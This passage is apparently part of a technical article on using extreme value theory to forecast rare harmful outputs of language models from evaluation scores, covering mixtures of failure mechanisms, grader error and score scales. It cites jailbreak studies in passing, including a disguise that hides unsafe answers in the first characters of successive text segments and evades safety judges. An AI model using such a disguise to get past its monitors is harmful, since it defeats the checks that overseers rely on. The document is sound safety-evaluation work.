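# Extrapolating rare AI failures from evaluation scores when failures have several causes

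## How evaluators extrapolate from the worst observed scores to rarer ones

Evaluators use tail extrapolation to estimate how bad an AI system's rarest failures will be from a sample too small to contain them. They score the system on a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, fit a curve to the highest scores and extend it to estimate scores too rare to appear in the sample. The curves come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima and other rare, large values. Hydrologists and insurers were using it decades before anyone applied it to AI.

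Evaluators need to extrapolate because models handle far more queries in deployment than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical evaluation set for a language model at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose, as in an example from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), that only one prompt in 100 million is likely to get a chat model to do something it should refuse. A test on a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred. Counting test failures helps little. If none of 1,000 test inputs fails, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000, because at that rate about one such test in twenty would show no failures. The same rate would produce about 300 failures in 100,000 inputs.

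Evaluators can also search for rare failures by optimising prompts against the model or by oversampling dangerous kinds of input. Jones and colleagues object that optimisation can find failures so rare that they would never occur in use, and can miss others if the search covers the wrong inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately provoking many severe failures may be dangerous. Extrapolation avoids these problems, but it needs an assumption about inputs nobody has seen.

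### Scores, quantiles and mixtures

The method requires a failure score, which is a number for each input or output that rises as the model comes closer to failing or as the failure gets worse. The score is therefore informative even when no failure has been observed. Jones and colleagues build theirs from the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled response to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A single response either contains instructions for making chlorine gas or it doesn't, so a tester who sampled one response to each of two queries would probably see two refusals even if their elicitation probabilities were 0.001 and 0.00001, a hundredfold difference.

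The evaluation set contains m inputs, which the evaluator scores before release, and the model meets a much larger number, n, in deployment. The methods below assume that both sets of inputs are drawn at random from the same distribution. The survival function S(x) is the fraction of inputs scoring above x. The extreme quantile Q(n) is the score that one input in n exceeds, so S(Q(n)) = 1/n.

Q(n) is not quite the worst score in deployment, which is random. The chance that at least one of n inputs scores above x is

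1 − (1 − S(x))^n,

and at x = Q(n) this comes to about 63%. Forecasters aim at Q(n) because it is a fixed number close to the random maximum. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of a bad query more directly, by taking the distribution of risk from the evaluation set itself. It split 7,725 queries into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment, and the forecasts were reliable. But there the deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set. At a hundred times the size, the formula needs S at levels where the evaluation set has no scores at all, and a simple count returns zero.

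Evaluators can also use the quantiles to calculate other measures of risk, such as the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers each of n queries once. This chance can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce a bad response. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 63%.

High scores can have more than one cause. A failure mechanism is a distinct cause of high scores, such as one kind of attack, one kind of task or an error by the grader. If the first mechanism accounts for a share w1 of the inputs and its scores have survival function S1, and so on for the others, then the scores as a whole are a mixture:

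S(x) = w1·S1(x) + w2·S2(x) + …, with weights that add up to 1.

Each term is a component, and a mixture tail is the upper end of a score distribution with two or more components. A component with a tiny weight adds almost nothing to S at ordinary score levels, but it can supply nearly all of the highest scores if its own scores run high enough.

### The limit theorem behind the curves

Extrapolation would be hopeless if tails could take any shape. In practice they mostly settle into one family, by a result known as the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem after the authors of two papers, De Haan and Balkema (1974), in *Residual life time at great age*, and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*. Take a distribution, keep only the values above a threshold u, and subtract u from each. As u rises towards the top of the distribution, the pattern of what is left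 approaches a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the original looked like. For a score X and a suitable positive number sigma, which may depend on u,

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + xi·y/sigma)^(−1/xi) for y > 0,

and the largest error over all y shrinks to zero as u rises. When xi = 0 the right-hand side becomes exp(−y/sigma). When xi is negative, the probability is zero wherever the bracket would fall below zero. Sigma sets the scale of the excesses and xi, the shape parameter, sets how heavy the tail is.

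According to *Extremes and regular variation* (2020), the theorem's limit holds if and only if the maxima of large samples have a matching limit. Pickands notes that all common continuous distributions meet this condition.

The sign of xi separates three kinds of tail:

- **Negative xi** means an upper limit, at u − sigma/xi. Someone who turns up at random for a bus that runs every ten minutes never waits longer than ten. That waiting time is uniform, for which xi is −1. Whether human life has a limit of this kind is a live dispute, and *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) treats it as a question about the sign of xi for ages at death above a high threshold.
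- **Zero xi** means an exponential tail. The wait for the next customer in a quiet shop is roughly like this: after twenty empty minutes, the expected remaining wait is the same as it was at the start. Every extra unit of score cuts the fraction of inputs above it by the same factor.
- **Positive xi** means a power law, as with personal fortunes. If xi is 0.5, the number of people above a given level of wealth falls fourfold each time the level doubles, and there is no level at which fortunes stop. Belzile, Dutang and colleagues (2022), in *A modeler's guide to extreme value software*, point out that such a tail has finite moments only of order below 1/xi, so at xi = 1 and above even the average is infinite.

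Small differences in xi greatly change the estimates for rare scores. If one input in 100 exceeds the threshold and sigma is 1, the score that one input in 100,000 exceeds is 3.7 above the threshold for a xi of −0.2, 6.9 above it for a xi of zero, and 14.9 above it for a xi of 0.2.

The theorem is about a limit and doesn't specify how high a threshold must be for the approximation to be good. The normal distribution is the standard cautionary example. Its limiting xi is zero, but Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, note that convergence is so slow that xi is negative for all practical purposes. Their formula for the effective xi at a finite threshold gives about −0.13 at the level that one value in 100 exceeds, and still about −0.05 at the level that one in 100,000 exceeds. Raising the threshold leaves evaluators fewer scores to fit, but setting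 it too low lets ordinary scores influence the curve. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold.

A property called threshold stability justifies extending the curve to rarer scores. If the excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, so do the excesses over any higher threshold v, with the same xi and a scale of sigma + xi·(v − u). A curve that is correct for moderately rare scores is therefore also correct for very rare ones, provided that the generalized Pareto form holds from u upwards.

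### Peaks over threshold

Peaks over threshold (POT) is the most direct use of the theorem. It treats the limiting distribution as exact above a chosen threshold and fits it to the scores there.

1. Choose a threshold u and keep the k scores above it, the exceedances. Subtract u from each to get the excesses y.
2. Estimate the fraction of all inputs above u as k/m.
3. Find the sigma and xi that make the observed excesses most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and it means maximising −k·log(sigma) − (1 + 1/xi)·Σ log(1 + xi·y/sigma), where the sum runs over the k excesses.
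4. Multiply the two parts together, which gives S(x) = (k/m)·(1 + xi·(x − u)/sigma)^(−1/xi) for any x above u.
5. Set S(x) equal to 1/n and solve for x. The forecast is Q(n) = u + (sigma/xi)·[(nk/m)^xi − 1], or u + sigma·log(nk/m) when xi is zero.

Hydrologists call the result of the last step a return level. The third step has no closed-form solution, so software has to search for the maximum, and the search can go wrong. Belzile and colleagues tested a range of R packages on 1,000 simulated samples with about 20 exceedances each. One package failed more often when xi was negative, because of poor starting values, and two others returned a suspicious number of estimates of exactly zero.

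The main advantage of POT is that maximum likelihood makes no assumption about the sign of xi, but the resulting estimate is noisy. In large samples, the standard error of xi is about (1 + xi)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances, provided xi is above −1/2. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) applied POT to toxicity scores from four language models, with 30,000 prompts for each and the threshold at the 95th percentile. That leaves about 1,500 exceedances per model, so the standard error is about 0.026 when xi is near zero. With 20 exceedances it would be 0.22, which is large enough to cover all three cases just compared.

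### The Hill estimator and Weissman's formula

An evaluator who is willing to assume a power law can get a steadier estimate. The Hill estimator, which dates from 1975, uses the fact that when scores follow a power law, the logarithm of the ratio between an exceedance and the threshold has an exponential distribution with mean xi. Averaging those logarithms therefore estimates xi. Sort the scores from the highest down as x1, x2 and so on, take the (k+1)th as the threshold, and compute

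xi = (1/k)·[log(x1/x(k+1)) + … + log(xk/x(k+1))].

Weissman's formula of 1978 then extends the power law from the threshold:

Q(n) = x(k+1)·(nk/m)^xi.

Here nk/m is how many times rarer the target is than the threshold. With m = 1,000 inputs, k = 50 and n = 100,000, the threshold is a one-in-20 score and the target is 5,000 times rarer. If xi is 0.5, the forecast is about 71 times the threshold.

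The standard error of the Hill estimator is about xi/√k, against (1 + xi)/√k for maximum likelihood, so at xi = 0.5 it is a third as large. However, the Hill estimator always returns a positive xi, whatever the data. Belzile and Davison also note that it is not location-invariant, so adding the same constant to every score changes the estimate even though the model is the same. This matters for failure scores because their zero point is often arbitrary.

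### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues designed a method for language models that fixes the tail's shape in advance instead of estimating it. They tested it on evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecasting for deployments of up to 90,000 queries in most experiments, and found that its forecasts were often accurate.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of the m queries and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). A p of 0.01 becomes −1.53, a p of 0.5 becomes 0.37 and a p of 0.99 becomes 4.60. Probabilities stop at 1, but these scores have no upper limit, so a rising line never runs into an impossible value.
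2. Take the ten highest scores and give each a plotting position, an estimate of the fraction of inputs that score above it. For the i-th highest score this is i/(m + 1). Jones and colleagues do not state the formula in their text, but Schwarzer and Niekum found that it matches the points in their main figure.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = a·score + b, to the ten points by ordinary least squares, with the log of the plotting position as the quantity to predict. The slope a is negative.
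4. Extend the line to log S = −log n. The forecast score is Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

A straight line in these units means that −log p for the worst query shrinks as a power of n, the number of queries. The worst query's p itself can rise abruptly. With a slope of −2, a hundredfold increase in n divides −log p by ten, which raises a p of one in a million to about one in four.

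The argument for a straight line starts from a related theorem about maxima, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which shows that the highest value in a large sample tends, after rescaling, to one of three distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, corresponds to xi = 0, and its log survival is almost exactly linear at high enough values. Jones and colleagues offer an intuition rather than a proof for why elicitation scores should belong to the Gumbel case. When developers train language models, the logarithm of the average loss falls steadily as the logarithm of the computation grows. Picking the worst of n queries is a little like running n steps of optimisation, so the worst score might also grow steadily with log n. In POT terms, the method sets xi to zero and estimates sigma as −1/a, using regression instead of maximum likelihood.

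### A clean example

Suppose a single mechanism produces all the scores, which follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that S(x) = exp(−x). An evaluator has m = 1,000 scores and wants the score that one input in 100,000 exceeds. That score is log(100,000), or about 11.5. This example removes sampling noise by setting each observed score to its theoretical value, which is log(1,001) = 6.91 for the highest, 6.22 for the second, and so on down to 4.61 for the tenth. POT and Hill use the top 50 scores, with the threshold at log(20) = 3.00, and each estimator takes the value that theory predicts.

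| Procedure | Scores used | Fitted values | Forecast for one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POT | top 50 | xi = 0, sigma = 1 | 11.5 |
| Gumbel-tail | top 10 | slope −1, intercept 0 | 11.5 |
| Hill and Weissman | top 50 | xi = 0.26 | 28.0 |
| Hill and Weissman, on exp(score) | top 50 | xi = 1 | 11.5, after taking logs |

POT and the Gumbel-tail method both give the right answer from scores no higher than 7. Hill's estimator is far off because it always fits a power law, and these scores have an exponential tail. Exponentiating the scores first turns that tail into an exact power law with xi = 1, and Hill's estimator then gives the right answer too. Real samples scatter around these ideal positions. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that, at this ratio of deployment to evaluation, the average Gumbel-tail forecast for exponential scores is about 1.5 above the expected highest deployment score.

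### The assumption that all three share

The three procedures treat xi differently, but all assume that the highest scores in the evaluation set come from the same tail as the higher scores not yet observed. Schwarzer and Niekum split this assumption into two requirements for the Gumbel-tail method. The log survival curve must stay nearly straight out to the deployment level, and the evaluation set must include the kinds of input that will produce the worst deployment scores. POT and Hill relax the first requirement by allowing curves of other shapes, but they depend equally on the second.

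Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the work by Jones and colleagues, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. In summer, many deep lakes have a layer some metres below the surface where the temperature drops sharply. Readings from the warm water above that layer can follow a regular pattern without showing that the drop exists.

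The exponential example behaves like such a lake if one input in 10,000 belongs to a second mechanism, whose scores start at 12 and are exponential from there. An evaluation set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of these inputs. In that case the evaluator sees only scores from the first mechanism and forecasts that one input in 100,000 will score above 11.5. A deployment of 100,000 contains about ten inputs from the second mechanism, and one input in 100,000 now scores above 14.4. The fitted line predicts that only one in 1.7 million will score that high. The limit theorem still holds for this mixture, whose tail is exactly exponential above 12. But the theorem's curve is correct only for thresholds of 12 or higher, and the highest score in the evaluation set is about 7.

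## Choosing a failure score whose tail can be extrapolated

POT, Hill and the Gumbel-tail method all start from a failure score that the evaluator has chosen. The choice affects the forecast, because xi depends on the scale of the score as well as on the model. Some scores also have tails that come mostly from the measuring method rather than the model's behavior.

### How a change of scale changes xi

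Any increasing function of a failure score is also a failure score. It ranks the inputs in the same order, so the top k inputs stay the same, and so does the mix of failure mechanisms among them. But the tail takes a different shape. Suppose X follows a power law, with P(X > x) = x^(−1/xi) for x above 1. Then

P(log X > y) = P(X > e^y) = e^(−y/xi),

which is the exponential tail, with mean xi, that the Hill estimator relies on. The shape parameter is positive for X and zero for log X. Squaring X would double it.

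Elicitation probabilities show the same effect. Suppose that, close to 1, the fraction of queries with an elicitation probability above p is proportional to (1 − p)². The value of xi then depends on how the evaluator writes the probability down:

| Scale | Upper end of the scores | xi |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | stops at 1 | −0.5 |
| Logit, log(p/(1 − p)) | exponential | 0 |
| Odds, p/(1 − p) | power law | 0.5 |

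A tail index therefore depends on the model, the set of inputs and the scale, so saying that a model "has a heavy tail" means very little unless the scale is given.

The true Q(n) can be converted from one scale to another, but a forecast of it depends on the scale used for fitting, because each method extends its curve on that scale. *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling* (Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan, 2010) gives an example from the North Sea. Engineers care about both the height of waves and the drag force on a platform, which is proportional to the height squared. The estimate of xi was −0.12 when the model was fitted to weekly maximum heights, which implies an upper limit, and 0.11 when it was fitted to the squares of those heights, which implies no upper limit. The height expected once in 100 years was 14.7 metres from the first fit and 16.3 metres from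 the second.

In theory, this disagreement should disappear at high enough levels. Wadsworth and colleagues prove that when xi is zero or negative, raising the variable to a power leaves its limiting xi unchanged. But the power does matter at the levels real records reach, which are well short of the limit. Wadsworth and colleagues suggest estimating the power together with the other parameters, so that the forecast includes some uncertainty about the scale.

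For language models the disagreement can be much larger. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. An evaluator extends a straight line through these two points to the one-in-100,000 query. The forecast probability is 0.017 on the −log(−log p) scale of the Gumbel-tail method and 0.50 on the logit scale. The two scales almost coincide when p is close to 1, but they differ greatly at the small probabilities evaluators usually have.

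### Scores with a ceiling

Many safety classifiers return a probability between 0 and 1. Zhou's toxicity scores came from one of these, Detoxify, and the fits to those scores were wrong in two opposite ways.

| Model | xi, raw probability, 95th percentile | xi, logit, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | −0.004 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 |

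The xi values fitted to the raw scores imply that scores have no upper limit, and for Mistral-Nemo no finite average, although no Detoxify score can exceed 1. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the generalized Pareto curve for three of the four models. When Zhou raised the threshold for Mistral-Nemo's raw scores to the 99th percentile, xi dropped from 1.21 to −1.01. On the logit scale, the curve passed the test for all four models at the 99th percentile, and the tails were exponential or slightly lighter.

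Zhou attributes the heavy tails to the bounded scale, and the algebra above suggests how they arise. Most completions are harmless, so even the 95th percentile of the scores is far below 1. At such low values, a probability is roughly the exponential of its logit, and exponentiating a variable with an exponential tail produces one with a power-law tail. The power law cannot continue up to 1, but most of the exceedances are too low to reveal where it breaks down.

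The value of −1 comes from the top of the range. About 14% of Mistral-Nemo's exceedances above the 99th percentile were higher than 0.9, and 9% were higher than 0.95. The generalized Pareto density is

(1/sigma)·(1 + xi·y/sigma)^(−1/xi − 1).

For xi between −1 and 0, the density falls to zero at the upper limit, which fits badly when scores bunch up just below it. Maximum likelihood therefore moves xi down towards −1, where the exponent is zero and the density is flat. Below −1, the density is infinite at the limit, and the likelihood grows without bound as the fitted limit approaches the highest score. The likelihood then has no maximum, and software tends to stop near −1. An estimate close to −1 is a sign that scores have piled up against a ceiling, and it does not show how much worse the model's outputs could get.

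Taking the logit removes the score's ceiling but cannot recover distinctions that are missing from the classifier's output. Zhou prints three Mistral-Nemo completions that Detoxify scored at 0.9956 (a violent threat in a story), 0.9951 (a rant about a football club) and 0.9978 (a quarrel between passengers). The logit spreads these scores out to 5.4, 5.3 and 6.1, but the differences probably reflect the classifier's confidence that the text is toxic and are a poor guide to how much harm it would do. An evaluator who wants to forecast severity needs a score that keeps rising with severity.

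### Judges that return only a few levels

Evaluators often ask a second language model to grade each response, and such judges tend to use few grades. The judge in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* returns only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If 50 responses out of 1,000 get a 1, the ten highest scores are identical, and the Gumbel-tail method cannot fit a slope. The Hill estimator returns zero because it averages logarithms of 1. POT with a threshold of 0.5 has only two different excesses, 0.25 and 0.5.

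Adding a little random noise to break the ties would let the software run, but the fitted tail would be the tail of the noise. The spacing of the grades is also arbitrary. The judge's instructions don't make the step from 0.75 to 1 equal to the step from 0.5 to 0.75, and a different spacing would give a different xi.

A better solution is to sample many responses to each query and use the grade only to classify each response as a failure or not. *Estimating Tail Risks* counts a grade of 0.75 or more as harmful and draws 10,000 responses per query for its reference estimates. The score becomes the fraction of harmful responses, which can take 10,001 values instead of five. It now measures the frequency of harm instead of its severity, so a query that produces a mildly harmful answer every time scores higher than one that produces a catastrophic answer once in a thousand responses.

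### Elicitation probabilities from limited samples

A fraction estimated from N responses is a multiple of 1/N. Most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues avoided this limit by reading the probability of one exact sentence from the model, which requires no sampling but doesn't count rewordings. When they tested for useful instructions in any wording, they drew 100 responses per query, or 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced any. The smallest possible estimate above zero was therefore 0.01 or 0.002.

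Any query below that floor will usually get an estimate of exactly zero, which makes its score on the −log(−log p) scale minus infinity. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran into the same problem with small transformer models and events rarer than one in 100,000. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned zero, which left the usual logarithmic measures of error undefined. A method that used the model's internal activations avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate the rarest events.

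Noise above the floor is more harmful because it can create a tail where none exists. Suppose 1,000 queries all have an elicitation probability of 0.01, and an evaluator draws 100 responses to each. About 370 queries will produce no hits, and about 18 will produce four or more. Typically, three of the top ten estimates will be 0.05 and the other seven will be 0.04. The Gumbel-tail method then forecasts that one query in 100,000 will have an elicitation probability above 0.105, about ten times the true value. With 10,000 responses per query, the highest of the 1,000 estimates would be about 0.013.

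The relative error of an estimate is roughly one over the square root of the number of hits. Ten hits give an error of about 30%, and getting them takes around 10/p responses for a query with probability p. Ten hits in 10,000 responses are still compatible with any probability from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of responses an evaluation needs. *Estimating Tail Risks* draws responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, made by shifting its internal activations, and weights each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

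### Grader error as a component of its own

Graders' false positives add a component to the mixture. When real failures are rare, this component can dominate the tail.

Suppose one response in 10,000 is a real failure. The grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe responses. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the formula for the fraction it will flag, where the true-positive rate is the share of real failures that the grader catches:

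false-positive rate + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true failure rate.

In this example, the grader flags a fraction 0.00109 of responses, or about 11 in an evaluation of 10,000. On average, 10 of these are safe and 0.9 are real failures. If the flagged responses get the highest scores, a curve fitted to the top ten mostly describes the grader's mistakes. A larger evaluation set doesn't help, because the numbers of mistakes and real failures grow in proportion. The forecast may be too high if the mistakes receive extreme scores, or too low if they displace a few real failures whose scores have a heavier tail.

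*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that when violations are rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than missed cases. Missing 10% of violations lowers the measured rate by a tenth, whereas a false-positive rate equal to the true violation rate roughly doubles it. The paper adds that the false positives were seldom pure noise, since experts who reviewed them usually found borderline material. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same imbalance in 21 automated graders used at MagicSchool, an educational AI company, where even a 1% false-positive rate swamped the real failures.

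Published error rates for safety graders are mostly well above 0.1%. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared their automated grader with human labels on 600 attempts to get past models' safeguards. The grader's false-positive rate was 2.3% overall and 7.6% for chemical threats, and it missed 23.6% of real successes. They had chosen 400 of the attempts so that the grader had flagged half of those 400, which probably makes the false-positive rate higher than in ordinary traffic. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of audio-language models, the judge flagged 43 of 314 responses that humans considered safe and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones.

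The choice of judge can affect the failure score more than the choice of model under test. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) used three small language models to judge whether responses complied with harmful requests. One flagged none of the generic refusals as compliant, another flagged 3% and the third 38%. For one attack, the reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the judge, which was also used to guide the attack. Larger judges may do better, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples from adversarial tests and found them only slightly better than chance on average.

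If a judge misses the failures caused by one mechanism, that mechanism can disappear from the tail. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safety judges on Chinese-language requests disguised in 21 ways. The most effective disguise hid the answer in the first characters of successive pieces of text, and the four target models gave unsafe responses to 976 of 1,076 such requests. All seven judges were worse at recognising these unsafe responses, so an evaluator relying on any of them would underestimate how many failures the disguise caused.

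Repeated sampling does not average out these errors. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of safe responses to a query, the estimated elicitation probability will settle near 0.001 even if the true value is one in a million. The false-positive rate also differs between queries, so the highest estimates may belong to the queries with the most false positives. In the sampling experiment by Jones and colleagues, a response counted as useful instructions if it contained a keyword. For chlorine gas the keyword was "bleach", so a refusal that warned about bleach would have counted as useful instructions.

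Scores that don't use a judge have similar problems. Zhou also scored the completions by how improbable their words were under another language model. The highest-scoring examples included a block of JavaScript and a stub ending in a stray end marker. Neither was a more severe failure than ordinary text.

### What to fix before looking at the tail

Evaluators who try several scales after seeing the results can choose the one with the most convenient forecast, perhaps without meaning to. Zhou recommends fixing in advance the transform, the sample size and the rule for choosing a threshold. Zhou switched to logits after the raw scores had fitted badly, and concedes that a similar series of reasonable-looking changes could produce a false positive elsewhere. A sensible plan would include one main scale without a ceiling and a second one as a check. If the two forecasts differ by a factor of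 30, as in the example above, the data are not enough to decide between them.

The plan should also include a human audit of the top k. Correcting for the grader's average error rate is rarely practical this far into the tail, since showing that its false-positive rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 hand-labelled safe responses, with the grader flagging none of them. Reading the 50 highest-scoring responses takes an afternoon. The readers should not see the grader's scores. When they find a false positive, the evaluator gives that response a corrected low score, still counts it in the total of m, and moves on to the next highest until there are k real exceedances. For elicitation probabilities, the readers check the flagged responses behind each of the top queries. Reading the top responses will not reveal failures that the grader scored low, so the audit also needs a random sample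 of responses that the grader passed.

The number of responses per query should depend on the lowest probability that will enter the fit. If the tenth-highest probability is likely to be near 0.01, each query in the top ten needs about 1,000 responses. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by stopping early on queries unlikely to be among the highest. The evaluator should then draw new responses for the remaining queries and use only those in the fit, because selection biases the first estimates upwards. The first round still has to be large enough to find the right queries. With 100 responses each, 37% of queries with a probability of 0.01 would show no hits, compared with fewer than 1% at 500 responses.

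## The conditions under which a mixture misleads the forecast

A human audit can remove grader errors from the highest scores, but the real failures that remain may still come from several mechanisms. According to extreme value theory, as the score level rises, the component of such a mixture with the heaviest tail eventually accounts for nearly all the scores above that level. A curve fitted at a high enough level would therefore describe the component that matters most, but an evaluation set of 1,000 inputs often doesn't reach that level. The forecast can then be far too low or, for some mixtures, far too high.

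### The heaviest tail wins in the limit

Suppose that a mixture has finitely many components, that the excesses of each component approach a generalized Pareto distribution, and that the largest xi among them is positive. The excesses of the mixture then also approach a generalized Pareto distribution, with that largest xi. This result is well known, and Haxholli and Lorenzi (2023) give a new proof of it in *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions*.

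The reason is easiest to see from the share of exceedances that each component supplies. At a threshold u, component i supplies the share

wi·Si(u)/S(u),

and the excesses of the mixture are the components' own excesses, combined in these proportions. If the components are power laws and the second has the larger xi, the ratio S1(u)/S2(u) is proportional to u^(−(1/xi1 − 1/xi2)), which shrinks to zero as u rises. The second component's share therefore approaches 1, however small its weight. The weight only affects how high u has to be.

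When no component has a positive xi, the theorem implies only that the mixture's xi, if it has one, is zero or negative. The mixture's xi isn't necessarily the largest of the components' values, because the component that dominates the tail may have a smaller xi than the others. For example, suppose that the fraction of queries with an elicitation probability above p is proportional to (1 − p)² for one mechanism and (1 − p)⁴ for another, when p is close to 1. The first mechanism dominates near 1 on any scale. Its xi is larger than the second's if the evaluator works with odds (0.5 against 0.25), but smaller if the evaluator works with probabilities (−0.5 against −0.25).

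Mixtures with infinitely many components need further conditions. Haxholli and Lorenzi studied the test errors of machine-learning models, where each possible training set gives its own error distribution. They extend the theorem to such families provided that xi varies continuously and all the components settle into their limiting behaviour by some common level. Without a common level, light-tailed components can combine into a heavy-tailed mixture. In one of their counterexamples, each component is exponential with mean 1/v, where v is uniform between 0 and 1. Every component has a xi of zero, but the mixture has S(x) = (1 − e^(−x))/x, which is close to 1/x at high scores, so its xi is 1.

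One of Haxholli and Lorenzi's simulations seems to have run into the same exception. They shifted each component with a positive xi upwards by xi^(−4), so that lighter tails started at higher scores, and then estimated xi from the pooled scores. The estimate was about 4 for every mixture whose largest component xi was below 4, which they treat as a failure of direct estimation. But the components' xi went down to zero, so the shifts had no upper limit. The fraction of shifts above s falls like s^(−1/4), so the shifts alone produce a power law with a xi of 4. The estimates were therefore right about the mixture, and the theorem doesn't cover it because its components have no common level.

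### Heavy tails hidden behind higher scores

A simpler example from the same paper shows a real failure of small samples. Half of the scores come from a distribution so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean, and the other half come from a normal distribution with a large mean. By the theorem, the mixture has the same xi as the heavy-tailed component. But in a small sample, every heavy-tailed score may be lower than the normal ones, and the sample's upper tail is then that of the normal distribution.

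For example, suppose the heavy half has S(x) = 1/x for x above 1, and the normal half has mean 10,000 and standard deviation 100. An evaluation set of 1,000 inputs contains about 500 from the heavy component, but there is a 95% chance that none of them scores above 10,000. An evaluator who fitted the normal scores perfectly would forecast that one input in 100,000 scores above 10,400. The true threshold is 50,000. The heavy component accounts for half of the evaluation set, but its scores are too low to affect the fit.

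Haxholli and Lorenzi found a similar pattern in real models. They trained Gaussian-process models, a standard tool for predicting time series, on 1,000 random subsets of the same data. Models whose predictions had the highest 97th percentiles often had a small or negative xi. When they pooled the predictions, the estimated xi was no larger for models that overfitted their training data. They did find a difference when they estimated xi separately for each model, which they call cross-tail estimation.

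### Where two power laws cross

The crossover level is the score above which the rarer component supplies more of the exceedances than the common one. It has a simple formula when both components are Pareto distributions, which are pure power laws. Let their survival functions be x^(−1/xi1) and x^(−1/xi2) for x above 1, with weights w1 and w2, and let xi2 be the larger. At the crossover the two contributions are equal:

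w1·x^(−1/xi1) = w2·x^(−1/xi2).

Collecting the powers of x on one side gives x^(1/xi1 − 1/xi2) = w1/w2, so the crossover level is

x* = (w1/w2)^(1/(1/xi1 − 1/xi2)).

The fraction of inputs above it is twice the rarer component's contribution, 2·w2·(x*)^(−1/xi2).

Suppose that 99% of inputs come from a mechanism with a xi of 0.25 and 1% from one with a xi of 0.5. The survival function of this two-Pareto mixture is

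S(x) = 0.99·x^(−4) + 0.01·x^(−2) for x above 1.

The exponent 1/xi1 − 1/xi2 is 4 − 2 = 2, so the crossover is at √99, or about 9.95. The fraction of inputs above it is 2 × 0.01/99, or one in 4,950.

| One input in | scores above | Share of those scores from the rarer component |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.13 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 6.07 | 27% |
| 4,950 | 9.95 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 33.0 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 100.5 | 99% |

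An evaluation set of 1,000 inputs contains about ten from the rarer component, but only about two of them are likely to be among the top 50 scores. There is an 82% chance that no score in the set reaches the crossover, while a deployment of 100,000 inputs has about 20 scores above it. The common component alone would put the one-in-100,000 score at 17.7, a little over half the true value of 33.0.

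The crossover depends strongly on the rarer component's weight, w2. For these two shapes, roughly 2·w2² of inputs score above it, so cutting w2 from 1% to 0.1% moves the crossover from one in 4,950 to about one in 500,000. It also moves further out when the two shapes are more alike. If the rarer component had a xi of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the crossover would be at about one in 480 billion. The rarer component would then supply under 7% of the scores above the one-in-100,000 level, so ignoring it would change the forecast very little.

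The table also shows that the change is gradual, so a sample that extends past the crossover may still not reflect the heavier tail alone. Haxholli and Lorenzi mixed power laws with xi of 1 and 0.5 and estimated the mixture's xi with the Pickands estimator, which uses the spacing of three of the higher scores. With equal weights, 1,000 points gave poor estimates on average, and 20,000 were enough. When the heavier component had a weight of only 20%, estimates were poor at 5,000 points and right at 50 million, and no sizes in between were reported. If both components start at 1, the crossover in the second mixture is at a score of 4. One input in ten scores higher than that, so even 5,000 points would include about 500 above the crossover.

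We can write the two-Pareto survival function as 0.01·x^(−2)·(1 + 99/x²), which is the heavier power law multiplied by a correction that fades as x rises. Belzile and Davison note that many methods based on the Hill estimator assume a form like this, known as the Hall–Welsh class. The theory works well when the correction is small, but here 99/x² is still about 22 at the level that one input in 20 exceeds. Belzile and Davison consider such corrections too hard to estimate to be useful in data analysis, so an evaluator can't simply add one to the fitted curve.

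### How common a heavy component must be

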